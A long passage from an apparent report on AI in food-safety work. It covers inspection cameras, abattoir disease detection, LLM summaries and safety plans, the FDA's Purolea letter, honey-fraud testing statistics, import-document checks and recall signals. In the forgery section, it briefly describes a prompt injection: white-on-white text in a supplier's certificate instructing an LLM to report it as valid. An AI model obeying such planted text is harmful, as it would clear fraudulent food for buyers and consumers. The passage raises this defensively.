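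Cameras that record many wavelengths of near-infrared light can find some materials that X-rays miss. Tushar and Mostafa describe a laboratory test in which one such system was 96.5% accurate at detecting 30 kinds of foreign material on chicken, in pieces as small as 2 mm square. But it mainly images the surface, so the pie factory would have to inspect the cod before adding the sauce.

Some of the best recent figures from a real production line come from Einsiedel, Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Quality Deviations in Poultry Processing Using Step-Specific YOLOv12 Models*. They mounted cameras above a line that makes ready-to-eat chicken products and labelled 2,000 images from each of four steps: forming, coating, frying and cooking. They trained one model for each step and another on all the images. The models were trained to detect seven types of visible quality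 defect, not bacteria. The table shows the share of each defect type that three of the models identified correctly.

| What the camera saw | Forming model | Cooking model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Bulge at the edge | 94% | 0% | 86% |
| Stray meat fibres | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Dark specks, such as charred bits | 0% | 37% | 65% |
| Missing coating | Not applicable | 82% | 67% |

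The forming model found nearly every bulge but none of the dark specks, which were rare in its training images. After cooking, the model missed every bulge and classed 31% of good products as missing some of their coating. A combined model trained on all four steps did better on several rare defects but still missed more than half of the stray fibres.

These models give each detection a confidence score, and the user sets the threshold the score must reach for the detection to count. The forming model correctly detected some dark specks at low thresholds but none above 0.4. An operator who raises the threshold to prevent false alarms could therefore unknowingly stop the model from detecting a rare defect.

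Steam and fat on the lens ruined the cooking images from two of the three production days. Einsiedel and colleagues could exclude those images, but a factory would still have to check the food. It needs software that detects a dirty lens and stops the line, because a camera with an obscured lens may show no defects.

Even the good figures may be too high. Einsiedel and colleagues split the images at random, so the training and test sets contained images from the same days. Tushar and Mostafa warn that this can inflate results and recommend testing on days or plants that are new to the model. Some members of the Einsiedel team work for Marel, which makes food-processing equipment, so they deserve credit for publishing such mixed results.

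*Vision-Based Automated Inspection of Box Meals for Food Portion Defects* (Lin, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a prototype that flagged 97.8% of images of defective lunches and 5.3% of images of good ones. At that rate, it would reject about 320 of every 6,000 good meals. In very dim light, the share of image patches it identified correctly fell from 91% to 77%.

Most of the defects were missing or small portions, and the only foreign object was a plastic cockroach. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hair, bone and clear plastic could be much harder to find. A factory buying a "foreign object detector" should ask which objects the supplier tested it on.

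The evidence is stronger for an older system that checks whole chickens. According to Tushar and Mostafa, it used visible and near-infrared light to inspect more than 100,000 carcasses on a commercial line, at 140 a minute. It correctly identified over 99% of the wholesome birds and over 96% of the unwholesome ones. At that speed, if 1% of birds were unwholesome, it could still miss about three of them an hour and wrongly flag up to 83 wholesome ones.

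### Rare diseases at the abattoir

Abattoirs also make release decisions. Meat inspectors and official veterinarians check carcasses for signs of disease before the meat can enter the food chain. For its June 2025 workshop, the FSA Science Council imagined a system that would photograph carcasses and use a model trained on thousands of annotated images to find signs of infection. The software could run on a device in the abattoir and produce results in real time.

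A rare disease may appear in few or none of the training images. Developers can adapt a model trained on other pictures, but they still need some examples of the disease. Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop suggested a central, anonymised collection of images, which would let developers pool rare cases from many sites. The participants also wanted independent checks at abattoirs with different cameras and lighting.

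Before anyone relied on the AI, participants wanted a shadow trial, ideally lasting six months or more. The AI would assess each carcass, but only the inspectors' decisions would count, and people would compare the two sets of results. Six months would cover a wide range of animals and conditions, but it may not be long enough for the rarest diseases. If an abattoir handles 1,000 carcasses a day and a disease affects one in 50,000, 130 working days will produce only two or three cases. Even if the AI found them all, that would be too few to show whether its sensitivity was 95% or 60%.

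The trial would also need a fair way to settle disagreements between the AI and the inspector. If the inspector's verdict always counts as correct, every disease that only the AI finds will be recorded as a false alarm. A veterinarian or laboratory could examine the disputed carcasses, along with a sample of those that both passed.

After the trial, participants favoured an arrangement they called "two in a box", in which the AI works alongside a human inspector. The AI would give a confidence score and its reasons, and the inspector would decide. This saves less labour than replacing the inspector, but the inspector may recognise a disease that was not in the AI's training data.

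AI could still gradually take over decisions, which participants feared and called "automation creep". The inspector might check every carcass at first, then only the ones the AI flags, and later the abattoir might employ fewer inspectors. To prevent this, participants wanted clear limits on what AI may decide and ongoing training so that inspectors keep their skills.

### Summaries of batch records

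A batch file might run to 80 pages, so a one-page summary would help a busy manager. An LLM can write one from the oven log, the inspection forms and scans of handwritten notes. The FSA Science Council's briefing describes similar certification software that would read quality records, identify missing data and suggest corrective actions. Published tests of LLM summaries of food batch records are hard to find, so a factory would have to measure for itself how often the summaries leave out something important.

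The summary for Tuesday's pies might correctly show that every recorded temperature met the limit, the X-ray machine was working and the *Listeria* result was pending, but leave out the gap in the oven log and the slow cooling of the sauce. Unless the manager read the file, she would find these omissions much harder to spot than a false statement.

The wording of the request can set a threshold for what the model reports. If the factory asks for "significant deviations", the model has to judge what is significant. It might leave out the slow cooling because the note looks routine and the file doesn't mention *Bacillus cereus*.

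Ordinary software without AI can prevent some of these omissions. It can number each deviation and show every open one on the release screen, whether or not the summary mentions it. It can also detect missing readings by counting them. An oven that records a temperature every ten seconds should produce 1,440 readings in four hours, so a count of 1,368 means that 12 minutes are missing. These checks would still miss a note that somebody left on a clipboard.

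An LLM may be more useful for finding problems than for summarising. It could compare the handwritten entries with the sensor data and list each contradiction with its page number. Workshop participants also suggested looking for data that seem too consistent or repetitive, which can be a sign of fraud. If the model misses something, the manager is no worse off than before, as long as she still reads the file.

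### Safety plans written by AI

A complete and accurate batch file is little help if the HACCP plan is wrong. If the plan sets no limit for cooling a sauce, nobody has to record how long the cooling took, and a dangerous batch could have a complete file with no deviations.

Many factories decide which hazards need a limit by scoring each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiplying the two scores. Suppose any hazard that scores 8 or more needs a limit. If an LLM drafting the plan for a sauce gives *Bacillus cereus* a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, the score is 6 and the sauce gets no cooling limit. If it had chosen 3 for likelihood, the score would have been 9 and the sauce would have needed a limit.

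The right number depends on whether the sauce cools quickly in shallow trays or slowly in deep tubs, and an LLM won't have that information unless someone provides it.

Small tests have shown this weakness. The trade magazine Food in Canada asked two AI tools for a HACCP plan for bottled apple juice. One followed the main HACCP principles and used a recognised method to choose the critical control points, but its risk assessment was generic. The other didn't use the classic template. A bulletin from the University of Idaho describes an earlier test of ChatGPT on food-safety documents, including a cleaning procedure for a mixer. Some results were promising and others fell well short. That test used a model from 2024 or earlier, so it is now out of date.

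Current models surely write better plans, but they can't inspect the factory. A reviewer should first follow the product from delivery to dispatch and ask staff what they do when equipment breaks down. She can then compare what she saw with the draft. Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop called a business's understanding of its own food system "compliance skill", and thought people needed to know why the existing controls were there before judging a change.

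It may be safer for the team to write the plan and then ask an LLM what they missed. An irrelevant suggestion wastes a few minutes of their time, and they are more likely to understand a plan they wrote.

### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

In April 2026 the FDA objected to the use of unreviewed AI documents by Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, not food. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company said during an October 2025 inspection that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which define what a drug should contain and how staff should make and check it.

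The FDA told Purolea that it must review AI-written documents to make sure they are accurate and meet the manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so was itself a violation. If the company starts making drugs again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output.

Purolea had also distributed drugs without first validating the process that made them. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have had to know what the law requires and look for what was missing, because checking each sentence the AI wrote would not necessarily have revealed it.

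DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the Purolea case as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. In Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), an attorney says the action doesn't mean the agency is against AI. The letter allows Purolea to use AI again with proper review.

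The company also had many problems besides its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, failed to test ingredients properly and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

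A company run like this would have been in trouble even without AI. The FDA's letter shows that the agency will treat a lack of human review as a violation in its own right, and that it won't accept the excuse that an AI tool didn't warn the company. The letter isn't evidence that AI made any drug dangerous, because the FDA doesn't identify a particular mistake in an AI-written document or link one to a contaminated product.

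The letter doesn't bind food factories. Drug makers work under stricter rules, and the EU has drafted rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. American drug makers must review batch records before release, whereas food factories can often review them afterwards. But a food factory that let AI write its safety plan without involving a preventive controls qualified individual would probably break the American food rule too.

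Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant, told NutraIngredients that staff should be able to defend what is in a quality document and explain why it is there. At the pie factory, somebody should be able to explain how quickly the white sauce has to cool and what can grow in it if it cools too slowly. Tuesday's pies should stay in the cold store until that person has decided what the slow cooling means for them, even if Thursday's *Listeria* result is clean.

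## Testing whether food is authentic

The fish in Tuesday's pies could be pollock even if it passed every check in the batch file, because an oven log and a *Listeria* test don't identify the species. A buyer who doubts a supplier has to test the food, check its paperwork, or do both. AI can help with either task. In the laboratory, it is usually a classifier, and its results depend heavily on the samples it was trained on.

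### From a sample to a verdict

A laboratory measures something that differs between the genuine food and the likely fraudulent version. It then compares the result with reference samples, which are foods whose identity it has good reason to trust. An analyst or software decides whether the sample differs from the references by more than natural variation would explain.

| Measurement | What the laboratory compares | What it can show | What it can miss |
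|---|---|---|---|
| DNA profile | A stretch of DNA with sequences from known species | Whether fish is cod or pollock | Usually, where the fish came from |
| Isotope ratio | The balance of two forms of carbon in different parts of the food | Maize or cane syrup in honey | Small amounts of rice, wheat or beet syrup |
| Spectrum | The sample's whole pattern of peaks with patterns from genuine food | Many kinds of change at once | The reason for the change |

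The carbon test for honey is a simple example. Maize and sugar cane contain slightly more carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, than most of the plants that bees visit. In genuine honey, the sugars and the protein have nearly the same proportion of carbon-13, so a wide gap between them suggests that someone added sugar from another plant.

Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023), in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, used this test in a survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Earlier researchers had measured 451 authentic honeys and set each limit at a 99.7% confidence level. Their limit for the gap between fructose and protein was 2.1 parts per thousand, which the centre raised to 2.49 to allow for measurement error. A honey that measures −22.6 for fructose and −25.5 for protein has a gap of 2.9, so it fails.

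The full test checks ten such gaps. If each limit wrongly fails 0.3% of genuine honeys, up to 3% could fail at least one, although the allowance for measurement error reduces this. The figure holds only for honeys that resemble the original 451.

None of this needs AI, but a spectrum is harder to judge by eye. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records how molecules respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. For each honey the centre measured this way, the signal had 65,536 points, too many for anyone to set a sensible limit for each one. A classifier can learn which combinations of values are typical and give each new sample a score, but somebody still has to choose the score that counts as a failure.

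### Training on frauds or only on genuine food

A developer can train a classifier on genuine honey and known frauds, or on genuine honey alone. A classifier trained on both learns what separates the two groups and has to put every new sample in one of them. One trained only on genuine honey learns its normal range and flags anything outside it.

| Honey in the jar | Model trained on genuine honey and rice-syrup frauds | Model trained only on genuine honey |
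|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and similar to the references | Passes | Passes |
| Diluted with a rice syrup like those in training | Fails | Fails if there is enough syrup |
| Diluted with a new beet syrup | May pass | Fails if the syrup changes the pattern enough |
| Genuine, but from a region missing from the references | Could go either way | Probably fails |
| Diluted with a syrup made to imitate honey | May pass | May pass |

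A laboratory could cover some of the gaps by using both models, but neither can detect fraud that leaves the measurements within the natural range.

Adding unusual honeys to the reference samples widens the normal range, which protects honest beekeepers from false alarms but also makes it easier for diluted honey to pass as normal. Models can also be trained on examples of fraud, but developers often make these by stirring a known syrup into honey, so the model learns about that syrup at the doses they happened to choose.

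### Why a good test score may not last

Genuine Mānuka, an expensive honey from New Zealand, can fail the carbon test because a natural process in the honey lowers the carbon-13 in its protein. *Review of methods applied in the 'From the Hives' survey* (2025), written for Defra, the UK's environment and food department, noted that the 451 reference honeys did not appear to include any genuine Mānuka. An honest exporter's honey could therefore fail because the reference samples included nothing like it. Other genuine foods can fail for the same reason after an unusually wet summer, or when growers plant a new variety of fruit.

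Collecting better reference samples is slow and expensive. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Exploring new methods to protect honey authenticity in the UK* (2025), the cost limits the performance of methods that compare a honey's overall pattern. Each sample also needs a reliable history. If a developer buys a diluted honey and records it as genuine, the model will be trained to accept diluted honey as genuine. The Government Chemist is the UK's official referee in disputes over food tests, and its *Protocol for the Collection of Honey Reference Samples* specifies the records a honey must have before it can be added to a database.

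Splitting the data at random can inflate a honey model's score, as it may have done for the chicken cameras. If a developer scans 100 jars five times each, scans of the same jar can end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising the jar. Splitting by jar is better, but jars from one harvest still share weather and flowers, so a fair test holds back a whole harvest, region or laboratory from training.

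Results can also vary between laboratories. The experts in Defra's review warned that the two machines used for the carbon test can have hidden biases that differ from one laboratory to another unless both machines are calibrated to the same standard. Defra's *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025) adds that methods differ in the smallest amount they can detect. If one laboratory can detect as little as 50 mg of a substance per kilogram and another can detect only 180 mg or more, they may report opposite results for the same honey.

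Fraudsters also change their methods. An older carbon test had caught maize and cane syrup for years, but Ždiniaková and colleagues found it ineffective on the suspicious honeys of 2021–22. They concluded that fraudsters had switched to syrups made mostly from rice, wheat or sugar beet. The centre expected its newer carbon test to detect these syrups only at levels above about 10%, compared with 1% for maize or cane.

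Rice syrup cost about €0.50 a kilogram and imported honey averaged €2.32 in 2021, so replacing a fifth of a 20-tonne load of honey with rice syrup would have saved a fraudster about €7,300. A classifier trained on maize-syrup frauds would have kept its excellent test score as fraudsters switched to rice syrup, because the score was based on old samples.

There seem to be few published figures for how far a honey classifier's accuracy falls with a new harvest, instrument or laboratory. In *Developing a New Testing Methodology for Honey Authentication*, published by the FSA, Anastasiadi, Kevei and colleagues applied machine learning to DNA tests and a light-based method. Such research can show that a method is promising, but a buyer also needs results on honeys from outside the project. The industrial X-ray model did much worse on low-contrast images, so buyers have good reason to ask a laboratory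 for its own figures.

### What an alarm is worth

As with the allergen labels, most alarms can be false even if a test stays as accurate as before. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 honeys, of which 2% are adulterated, and the test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 19 of the 20 adulterated honeys and 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so only 19 of the 68 alarms (28%) are correct.

A buyer who dropped the supplier after every alarm would do so over 49 genuine deliveries and 19 fraudulent ones. Large suppliers would be the most likely to be dropped wrongly. If the errors are independent, a supplier that sends 50 genuine consignments in a year has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in that year. If its honey is unusual, the errors won't be independent, and the honey may fail repeatedly, which would look like persistent fraud.

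The same result follows from odds:

odds of fraud after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often an alarm occurs with adulterated honey than with genuine honey. Here it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Before the test, the odds that the honey is adulterated are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, so an alarm raises them to 19 to 49.

A classifier's score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developer trained it on equal numbers of genuine and adulterated honeys, and it gives a sample a score of 0.95. Even if the score is well calibrated, it means a 95% chance of fraud only where half of all honeys are adulterated. Where only 2% are adulterated, the same score means a 28% chance of fraud.

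Forensic scientists call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. Defra's framework uses honey as an example. Honey's main sugars are fructose and glucose, but a sweet liquid with those sugars may well be syrup.

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Another test with the same accuracy, run on the 68 flagged honeys, would flag about 18 of the adulterated ones and two or three of the genuine ones, so 88% of the honeys flagged twice would be adulterated. Repeating the first test might reveal that samples were mixed up, but a genuine but unusual honey would fail again. The framework also warns against counting one substance twice because two instruments found it.

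Information about the supplier matters as much as the laboratory's accuracy. If a tip-off, a price too low for the genuine product or the supplier's poor record raises the chance of fraud to 50% before testing, 95% of alarms from the same test will be correct.

### The honey dispute

Ždiniaková and colleagues tested 320 samples of imported honey, which authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland sent between October 2021 and February 2022. They classed 147 (46%) as suspicious, including 66 of 89 from China, 14 of 15 from Turkey and all ten from the UK. The British honey may have come from other countries and only passed through UK processors. (Defra's review counts 13 UK samples, not ten.)

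An EU survey in 2015–17 had found 14%, but with different methods, so the rise doesn't have to mean more fraud.

A honey counted as suspicious if it failed any one of six tests. This rule catches more fraud but also produces more false alarms. If each test independently flagged 5% of genuine honeys by mistake, 26% of genuine honeys would fail at least one. Of the 147 suspicious honeys, 44% had two to five markers of added syrup, so about 82 apparently failed on a single finding. The tests showed only whether a marker was present, so nobody could estimate how much syrup a honey contained.

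Defra and the FSA asked a small group of experts to assess the methods. Their review gave the findings very different weights.

| Finding | Weight the UK experts gave it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon ratios outside the limits | High | Mānuka honey, or natural variation |
| AFGP, a marker of rice syrup | High | Traces of bee feed or cross-contamination |
| DFA, which forms when fructose is heated | Undecided | Heat used to remove water |
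| Longer chains of sugars | Low | Honey that left the hive before bee enzymes could break them down |
| Mannose, a minor sugar | Low | Natural presence, as in chestnut and linden honey |

The last two were the survey's most frequent flags, which is the main reason the two groups of scientists drew such different conclusions from the same results.

Much of the argument concerns Chinese honey. Producers in China often harvest early and remove the water by machine, and UK importers say this causes false alarms, according to Michael Walker, who chaired the review group, in Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity* (2026). The proposed explanation for mannose is that yeast grows in the wet honey and releases the sugar when the yeast cells break down, but Defra's framework says nobody has shown this by experiment. Early harvesting is questionable anyway, because the legal definition of honey says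 that bees leave it in the comb to ripen and mature.

Beekeepers feed sugar to their bees when nectar is scarce. The experts thought a syrup level below 5–10% in honey was unlikely to come from fraud for profit and might come from leftover feed. They suggested that feed could persist in a hive for up to eight weeks but had no published evidence for that.

The review group wanted laboratories to replace "suspicious" with "flag for further investigation" and publish nothing until that investigation was complete. That may be too cautious for a survey meant to show where to look for fraud. The Joint Research Centre had already said that its results described one period and shouldn't be generalised. It also disclosed that its accreditation didn't cover the methods, so authorities might have to retest before acting.

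#### How the references change the evidence

Defra's framework, written by a working group that Walker also chaired, shows how much the strength of a finding depends on the reference data. In its example, a laboratory finds mannose in a honey. The group assumed, for illustration, that 95% of adulterated honeys contain mannose, and tried three figures for the percentage of genuine honeys that do. The last two columns apply the odds formula above.

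| Genuine honeys that contain mannose | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud if 2% of honeys are adulterated | Chance if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 66% | 96% |
| 8% | 12 | 20% | 75% |
| 25% | 4 | 7% | 49% |

The laboratory result is the same in all three rows. The 8% and 25% come from published surveys of honeys, on the assumption that the mannose in them did not come from adulteration. Not all the scientists who found the mannose believed that. The 95% is probably also too high, because some syrups contain no mannose, and a lower figure would weaken the evidence further.

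Finding AFGP in a honey is much stronger evidence of added rice syrup. Two studies found none in 266 genuine Chinese honeys, and the group calculated a likelihood ratio of about 256 from those results. But some rice syrups contain very little AFGP, so its absence doesn't show that a honey is free of rice syrup.

#### What official scientists said about the databases

The UK's advice has been consistent for years. In *From beehive to jar honey authenticity explained* (2021), the Food Standards Agency advised local authorities not to take enforcement action on NMR results alone, partly because outsiders couldn't always examine the databases the results relied on. It told them to weigh the results alongside other tests and records that trace the honey back to the hive. Mumford (2022), then the agency's head of science, said in *From beehive to jar, the complexities of honey authenticity* that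 no single test could settle whether honey was authentic.

Many of these databases belong to private laboratories, which have a commercial reason to keep them secret. In a dispute, Defra's framework would still let independent experts put up to 150 questions to the owner under a confidentiality agreement. They would ask, for instance, whether the database covers the relevant regions and seasons, and whether the laboratory compared a Mānuka honey with all its references or only with other Mānuka. They would also ask about the chain of custody, the record of who held each reference sample between collection and the laboratory. One database owner tried the questions and could answer most of them fairly easily.

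Machine learning played little part in the EU survey. The centre used fixed limits and a list of markers to flag honeys, with a commercial NMR database and its software only as supporting evidence in some cases. The dispute is therefore mainly about reference data, and a classifier trained on the same honeys would have the same weakness. It might also be harder to challenge, because an importer can dispute a single marker such as mannose more easily than a score that combines hundreds of signals.

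#### Where it stands in 2026

The scale of honey fraud is still unknown. The Government Chemist's *Understanding honey fraud and the role of authenticity testing* (2026) attributes this to differences between testing methods and the lack of an agreed approach. Walker told Food Manufacture that published estimates of global honey fraud range from 10% to 70%, depending on the jurisdiction.

EU law requires honey blends labelled after 14 June 2026 to list their countries of origin with percentages, and the European Commission is to introduce common methods for detecting added sugar. Britain hasn't adopted the labelling change. The percentages give investigators a claim to check, though a dishonest packer can print false ones.

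*‘Damning results’: Australia investigates alleged food fraud in supermarkets* (Yow, 2026) reports that Australia's consumer watchdog is looking into supermarket products after forensic tests flagged misleading claims of origin and possible adulteration. It is sensible to use the tests to start an investigation rather than to replace one.

### Certificates and import papers

Documents can show things that laboratory tests can't, such as who owned the honey and when. Two of the cases at the FSA Science Council's workshop concerned software that reads such documents.

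In the certification case, the software would prepare evidence for an auditor. It would turn scans and handwritten logs into text, find the passage that answers each of a scheme's questions, which may number in the hundreds, and draft the answers. Participants told the FSA Science Council that falsified records could lead to wrong answers. If a log falsely records that 12 tonnes of honey came from a cooperative's own hives, the software can quote the log accurately and still give the auditor the wrong origin.

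One remedy is to compare the log with facts the packer doesn't control. If the cooperative has 200 hives that yield about 25 kg each, it can supply only about 5 tonnes. Investigators call this check a mass balance. Software could run one for every supplier, while an auditor has time for only a few. Participants also wanted the software to consider who made each log entry and the order of the entries.

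A neatly organized pack of evidence may discourage auditors from asking questions. The participants therefore wanted the software to record who challenged its answers and how often. Six months without a challenge would mean either that the software is excellent or that auditors have stopped checking its answers. Certification standards and their interpretations also change, so the developer would have to update and retest the system each time.

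In the port case, officers now check health certificates, invoices, packing lists and shipping manifests by hand. According to the FSA Science Council, the FSA and software developers are exploring using LLMs for this work. A model could translate a certificate, compare its weights with those on the invoice and flag suspicious edits. Other software could detect a sudden rise in imports of a product from a region that had never sent it before. Officers would then have more time to open containers and investigate fraud.

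Import papers are often handwritten, badly scanned or in other languages. If a stamp hides part of a certificate number, an LLM may supply digits that look right. Participants wanted developers to train systems on the full range of real documents and to run a shadow trial before using them, as at abattoirs. They thought a pass or fail might be enough for clear cases. In other cases, an officer needs the reasons, not least because an importer whose food is refused will ask for them.

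### Forgery with AI

The FSA Science Council warns that AI could also help criminals counterfeit labels, forge documents and find weak points in food controls. This is a prediction, and the Council cites no actual cases.

Forgers could plausibly use LLMs to fake the documents that support a food's authenticity. Making an invoice, a health certificate and a year of temperature records agree used to take some skill. An LLM can produce the whole set in minutes, in good English and with realistic variation in the temperatures, so checks for spelling mistakes, copied numbers and suspiciously regular data will probably catch fewer forgers. Someone could also run a forged certificate through a commercial checking tool and keep editing it until it passed.

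A document can even contain an attack on the software that reads it. For example, someone could use white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see, to instruct an LLM to report that the certificate is valid. The software should therefore treat everything in a supplier's document as evidence and never as an instruction, and it shouldn't be able to clear a consignment.

Buyers are better protected if they check a document with the organisation that supposedly issued it, using contact details from another source. Honey entering the EU, for example, has an official entry document with a reference number that authorities can look up in TRACES, the European Commission's online system for such imports. The weight, date and recipient must also match, since a forger can copy a real number. A digital signature can confirm who issued a certificate, but not that the issuer told the truth.

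### Accepting or rejecting a consignment

Suppose 20 tonnes of honey are on hold because a classifier scored the sample at 0.95. The buyer's reviewer needs the measurements behind the score and the smallest amounts the laboratory could have detected. She also needs to know how many reference honeys came from the same region, season and type of processing, and how the model performed on harvests that weren't in its training data. If the laboratory won't provide any of this, she should treat the score as a reason to test again elsewhere.

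She should then ask the supplier for an explanation before accusing it. If the laboratory found DFA, the supplier may be able to show that it heated the honey to remove water. The supplier should also receive part of the original sample so that it can commission its own test.

| What the reviewer finds | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| One alarm, and few references for this type of honey | Hold the consignment and find a laboratory with suitable references |
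| One alarm, good references and convincing records | Hold it and run a different kind of test |
| Alarms from two independent tests, and records that don't add up | Reject it and report the suspected fraud |
| No alarm, but nobody can confirm the certificate | Hold it until the issuer replies |
| No alarm, and records that outside sources confirm | Accept it and keep a sample |

A clean result can also be wrong. In the example of 1,000 honeys, 931 of the 932 that passed were genuine, but that assumes the test can detect the syrup being used. If fraudsters have switched to a new syrup that the test misses, nearly all of the 20 adulterated honeys could pass. When an expensive ingredient is offered at a surprisingly low price, the reviewer should check the records even after a clean result.

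Rejecting a consignment also takes less proof than accusing its supplier of fraud. If the contract allows it, a buyer can refuse honey because nobody can verify where it came from. A classifier's score alone is not enough for an accusation, because the buyer needs evidence that would hold up under questioning by the supplier's own expert.

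## Withdrawing and recalling products

Once a bad batch has left the factory, somebody has to notice the problem, decide whether it is a hazard, find every affected batch, and tell shops and the public. AI can help with each step, but a mistake at any of them can leave dangerous food in people's kitchens.

| Step | What AI can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a signal | Sort complaints, news and foreign alerts by likely hazard | A rare hazard gets the label of a common one |
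| Decide whether it is a hazard | Group similar reports and compare them with test results | A few real cases look like chance |
| Find every affected batch | Follow an ingredient through the production records | The records lack a link |
| Tell the trade and the public | Draft notices and answer questions | A batch code is wrong, or the notice is out of date |

### Noticing a signal

The first sign of a problem may be a customer's complaint, a laboratory result, a news story or a recall in another country. The FSA looks for these signals with an AI tool it developed, the Signals Prioritisation Dashboard. *Annual Report of Incidents, Resilience and Prevention 2024/25* (Johnson, 2025) states that the agency monitored 12,504 signals that year. Staff used 810 of them in intelligence assessments and referred 36 for investigation. The signals led to 18 new incidents in which food had to come off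 the market, or about one for every 700 signals.

In one case, the signals team found a news story about the recall of a chocolate snack that contained undeclared milk. Nobody had told the FSA, which then issued an allergy alert.

Johnson and Whitby report 51 referrals from the 12,700 signals the agency processed in 2025/26. The two reports count different things, so the rise from 18 to 51 doesn't show that the tool has improved. Neither report estimates how many real hazards the tool missed. Johnson mentions that some signal sources were offline for long periods. Software should warn users when a source goes offline, because they could otherwise mistake a broken feed for a week without problems.

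The best public test of software for this step is a 2025 contest with about 260 participants. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which used 6,644 food-incident reports that experts had labelled by hand. Contestants trained their systems on 5,082 reports and adjusted them on another 565, and the organisers hid the labels of the remaining 997 for the final test. Each system had to name the hazard and the product, first in broad categories ("allergens", "fruits and vegetables") and then exactly ("milk and products thereof", "ice cream").

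| | Broad labels | Exact labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards to choose from | 10 | 261 |
| Products to choose from | 22 | 1,256 |
| Best score (maximum 1) | 0.8223 | 0.5473 |
| Better of two simple systems | 0.667 | 0.183 |

The scores are not percentages of correct answers. For each label, the organisers combined a system's sensitivity with its precision, the share of reports it put under that label that belonged there:

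F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision ÷ (sensitivity + precision)

They then averaged F1 over all the labels, so a label with five reports counted as much as one with 500. The final score was the mean of the hazard and product averages, and a product label counted only if the system had the hazard right. A system that got every hazard right and every product wrong would score 0.5, so the best score for exact labels is not impressive.

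The main difficulty was that most labels were rare. On average, there were about 25 reports for each exact hazard and five for each product, but a few labels had far more. Several teams used LLMs to write extra examples for the rare labels, which Randl and colleagues found very effective. Even so, there were some reports that no system classified correctly.

As with undeclared allergens, a good average can hide a complete failure on a rare hazard. Averaging over labels helps, but with ten broad hazards, a system that scored 0.91 on nine and zero on the tenth would still average 0.82. In the contest, the systems labelled reports of "migration" (usually chemicals that pass from packaging into food) as "chemical" in 90% of cases. That mistake is fairly harmless, since the same toxicologist would probably read both, but labelling an allergic reaction as a complaint about taste could be fatal.

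The contest was also easier than a factory's real task because the reports were official recall notices, mostly from 2012 to 2022, so somebody had already found the hazard and described it in clear English. A factory also has to interpret complaints such as a mother's report that the pie "made his tongue feel funny", which doesn't mention an allergen. However, the teams used models from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably do better.

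### Complaints with fabricated photographs

An image generator can add a shard of glass to a photograph of a cod pie in seconds, and making the fake convincing no longer takes any skill. Someone who sends such a photograph to the company may want a refund or to hurt the company. There seem to be no official figures on how often this happens with food.

Software that counts complaints is especially easy to manipulate. Twenty messages about glass in one batch would look like a serious fault, even if one person had sent them all.

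A factory could buy a detector for AI-made images, but it shouldn't dismiss complaints based on the detector's results alone. When few of the photographs are fake, many of its alarms will be false, as with honey. An edited picture doesn't prove that the complaint is false either, because many phones sharpen and retouch photographs automatically.

It is better to ask the customer for things that are harder to fake than a photograph, such as the batch code, the packaging and the object itself. The factory can compare these with the X-ray images and samples it kept from that batch. If the customer reports an injury or an allergic reaction, someone should investigate at once, even if the photograph looks odd.

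### Deciding whether it is a hazard

AI can group complaints that describe the same problem in different words and check whether the batches they mention share a supplier or a production line. A person then has to judge whether the pattern means the food is dangerous, often before there is proof.

In June 2026 Nara Organics recalled all its whole-milk infant formula after three babies who had drunk it developed infant botulism. CBS News' *Organic formula brand issues recall after 3 babies diagnosed with infant botulism* (2026) reports that no lot had tested positive for the bacteria. The babies lived in three states, so the cases would hardly have stood out in a count of complaints. Symptoms can also take weeks to appear after a baby swallows the spores. A system that waited for a positive test or a larger cluster would have left the formula on sale.

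Official reassurances can also turn out to be wrong. Johnson and Whitby describe how, in December 2025, the FSA noticed that a manufacturer was recalling infant formula in the EU because of possible cereulide, and asked the authorities concerned, who said that the UK was unaffected. In January, after more tests on retained samples, the FSA learned that affected products had reached the UK. The recalls eventually affected 99 countries and territories. Software that relied on the official answer and closed the alert in December would have been wrong.

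AI may also find the wrong cause. In May 2024 health officials noticed a rise in severe *E. coli* infections, and many of the patients had eaten sandwiches. A program could quickly list the ingredients the sandwiches had in common, but most sandwiches contain bread and some kind of spread, so a shared ingredient may not be the cause. The investigators first considered mayonnaise but ruled it out because the sandwich makers bought it from too many suppliers. They then traced the lettuce, and two studies comparing patients with other people supported the link to sandwiches containing lettuce. Businesses withdrew and recalled sandwiches, wraps and salads as a precaution.

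### Finding every affected batch

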